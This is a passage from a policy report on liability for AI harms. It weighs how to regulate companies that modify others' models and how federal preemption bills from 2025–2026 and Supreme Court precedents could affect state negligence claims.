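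They compare three policies. A government could regulate the modifiers directly, for example by requiring them to test for new dangerous capabilities or report incidents. This would address the source of the new risk, but modifiers are numerous, some are individuals, and they may know too little about the original model to test it properly. A government could instead require the original developer to limit what others can change. That is easier to enforce because it involves a few large companies, but developers might become too restrictive, and the regulator might be unable to act directly against a modifier who got round the limits. Finally, a government could pass no new rules and either clarify how tort law applies or publish voluntary guidance. This would burden companies least but might not reduce the risk enough.

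Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both original developers and the companies that modify their models, along with some duties on original developers to reduce the risks of modification. They would regulate modifiers directly only where those companies could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Their paper is a policy analysis and does not measure the effects of any rule. It fits reasonably well with the game-theory result, since both support duties for the original developer but not as a complete solution. The recommendations are harder to apply to open-weight models, which their developers no longer control.

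### Whether Congress will override state law

American product liability and negligence law comes mostly from the states, so Congress could change the whole dispute by pre-empting (overriding) state law. If it pre-empted only AI-specific statutes, general laws would matter more, because they would be the main state laws left. If it pre-empted general laws too, many victims could lose their claims.

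In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The ban exempted general laws that treated AI the same way as comparable technology. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law.

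A new attempt followed on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

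The general duty to take reasonable care applies to everyone, so on an ordinary reading it is not a law "targeting" AI development. The Future of Life Institute's bill would be much more vulnerable because it singles out AI developers. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty of care might also be vulnerable. Although judges would create it, it would apply specifically to developers of AI agents, and a defendant could argue that it was in effect a state law targeting AI.

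Small changes in a preemption bill's wording could greatly change which state laws it blocks. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft as covering state laws "related to" AI development, which could be much broader in a statute than similar-sounding phrases. In Morales v. Trans World Airlines (1992), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state laws "relating to" airline rates stopped states from using even their general consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements.

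Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A federal duty of care would help injured people only if they could sue under it themselves or keep their state claims. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, an earlier federal proposal that Ramakrishnan cites, would have the FTC enforce its duty of care.

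Even a clause that explicitly preserves state claims might not fully protect them. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), the Supreme Court held that a federal car safety standard blocked a negligence claim over a missing airbag, although the statute preserved such claims in general terms. The standard had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety devices, which the lawsuit would have removed. A developer whose model had passed a federal review could make a similar argument, especially if the law left it free to choose its own safeguards. Neither draft was known to have become law by early December 2026.
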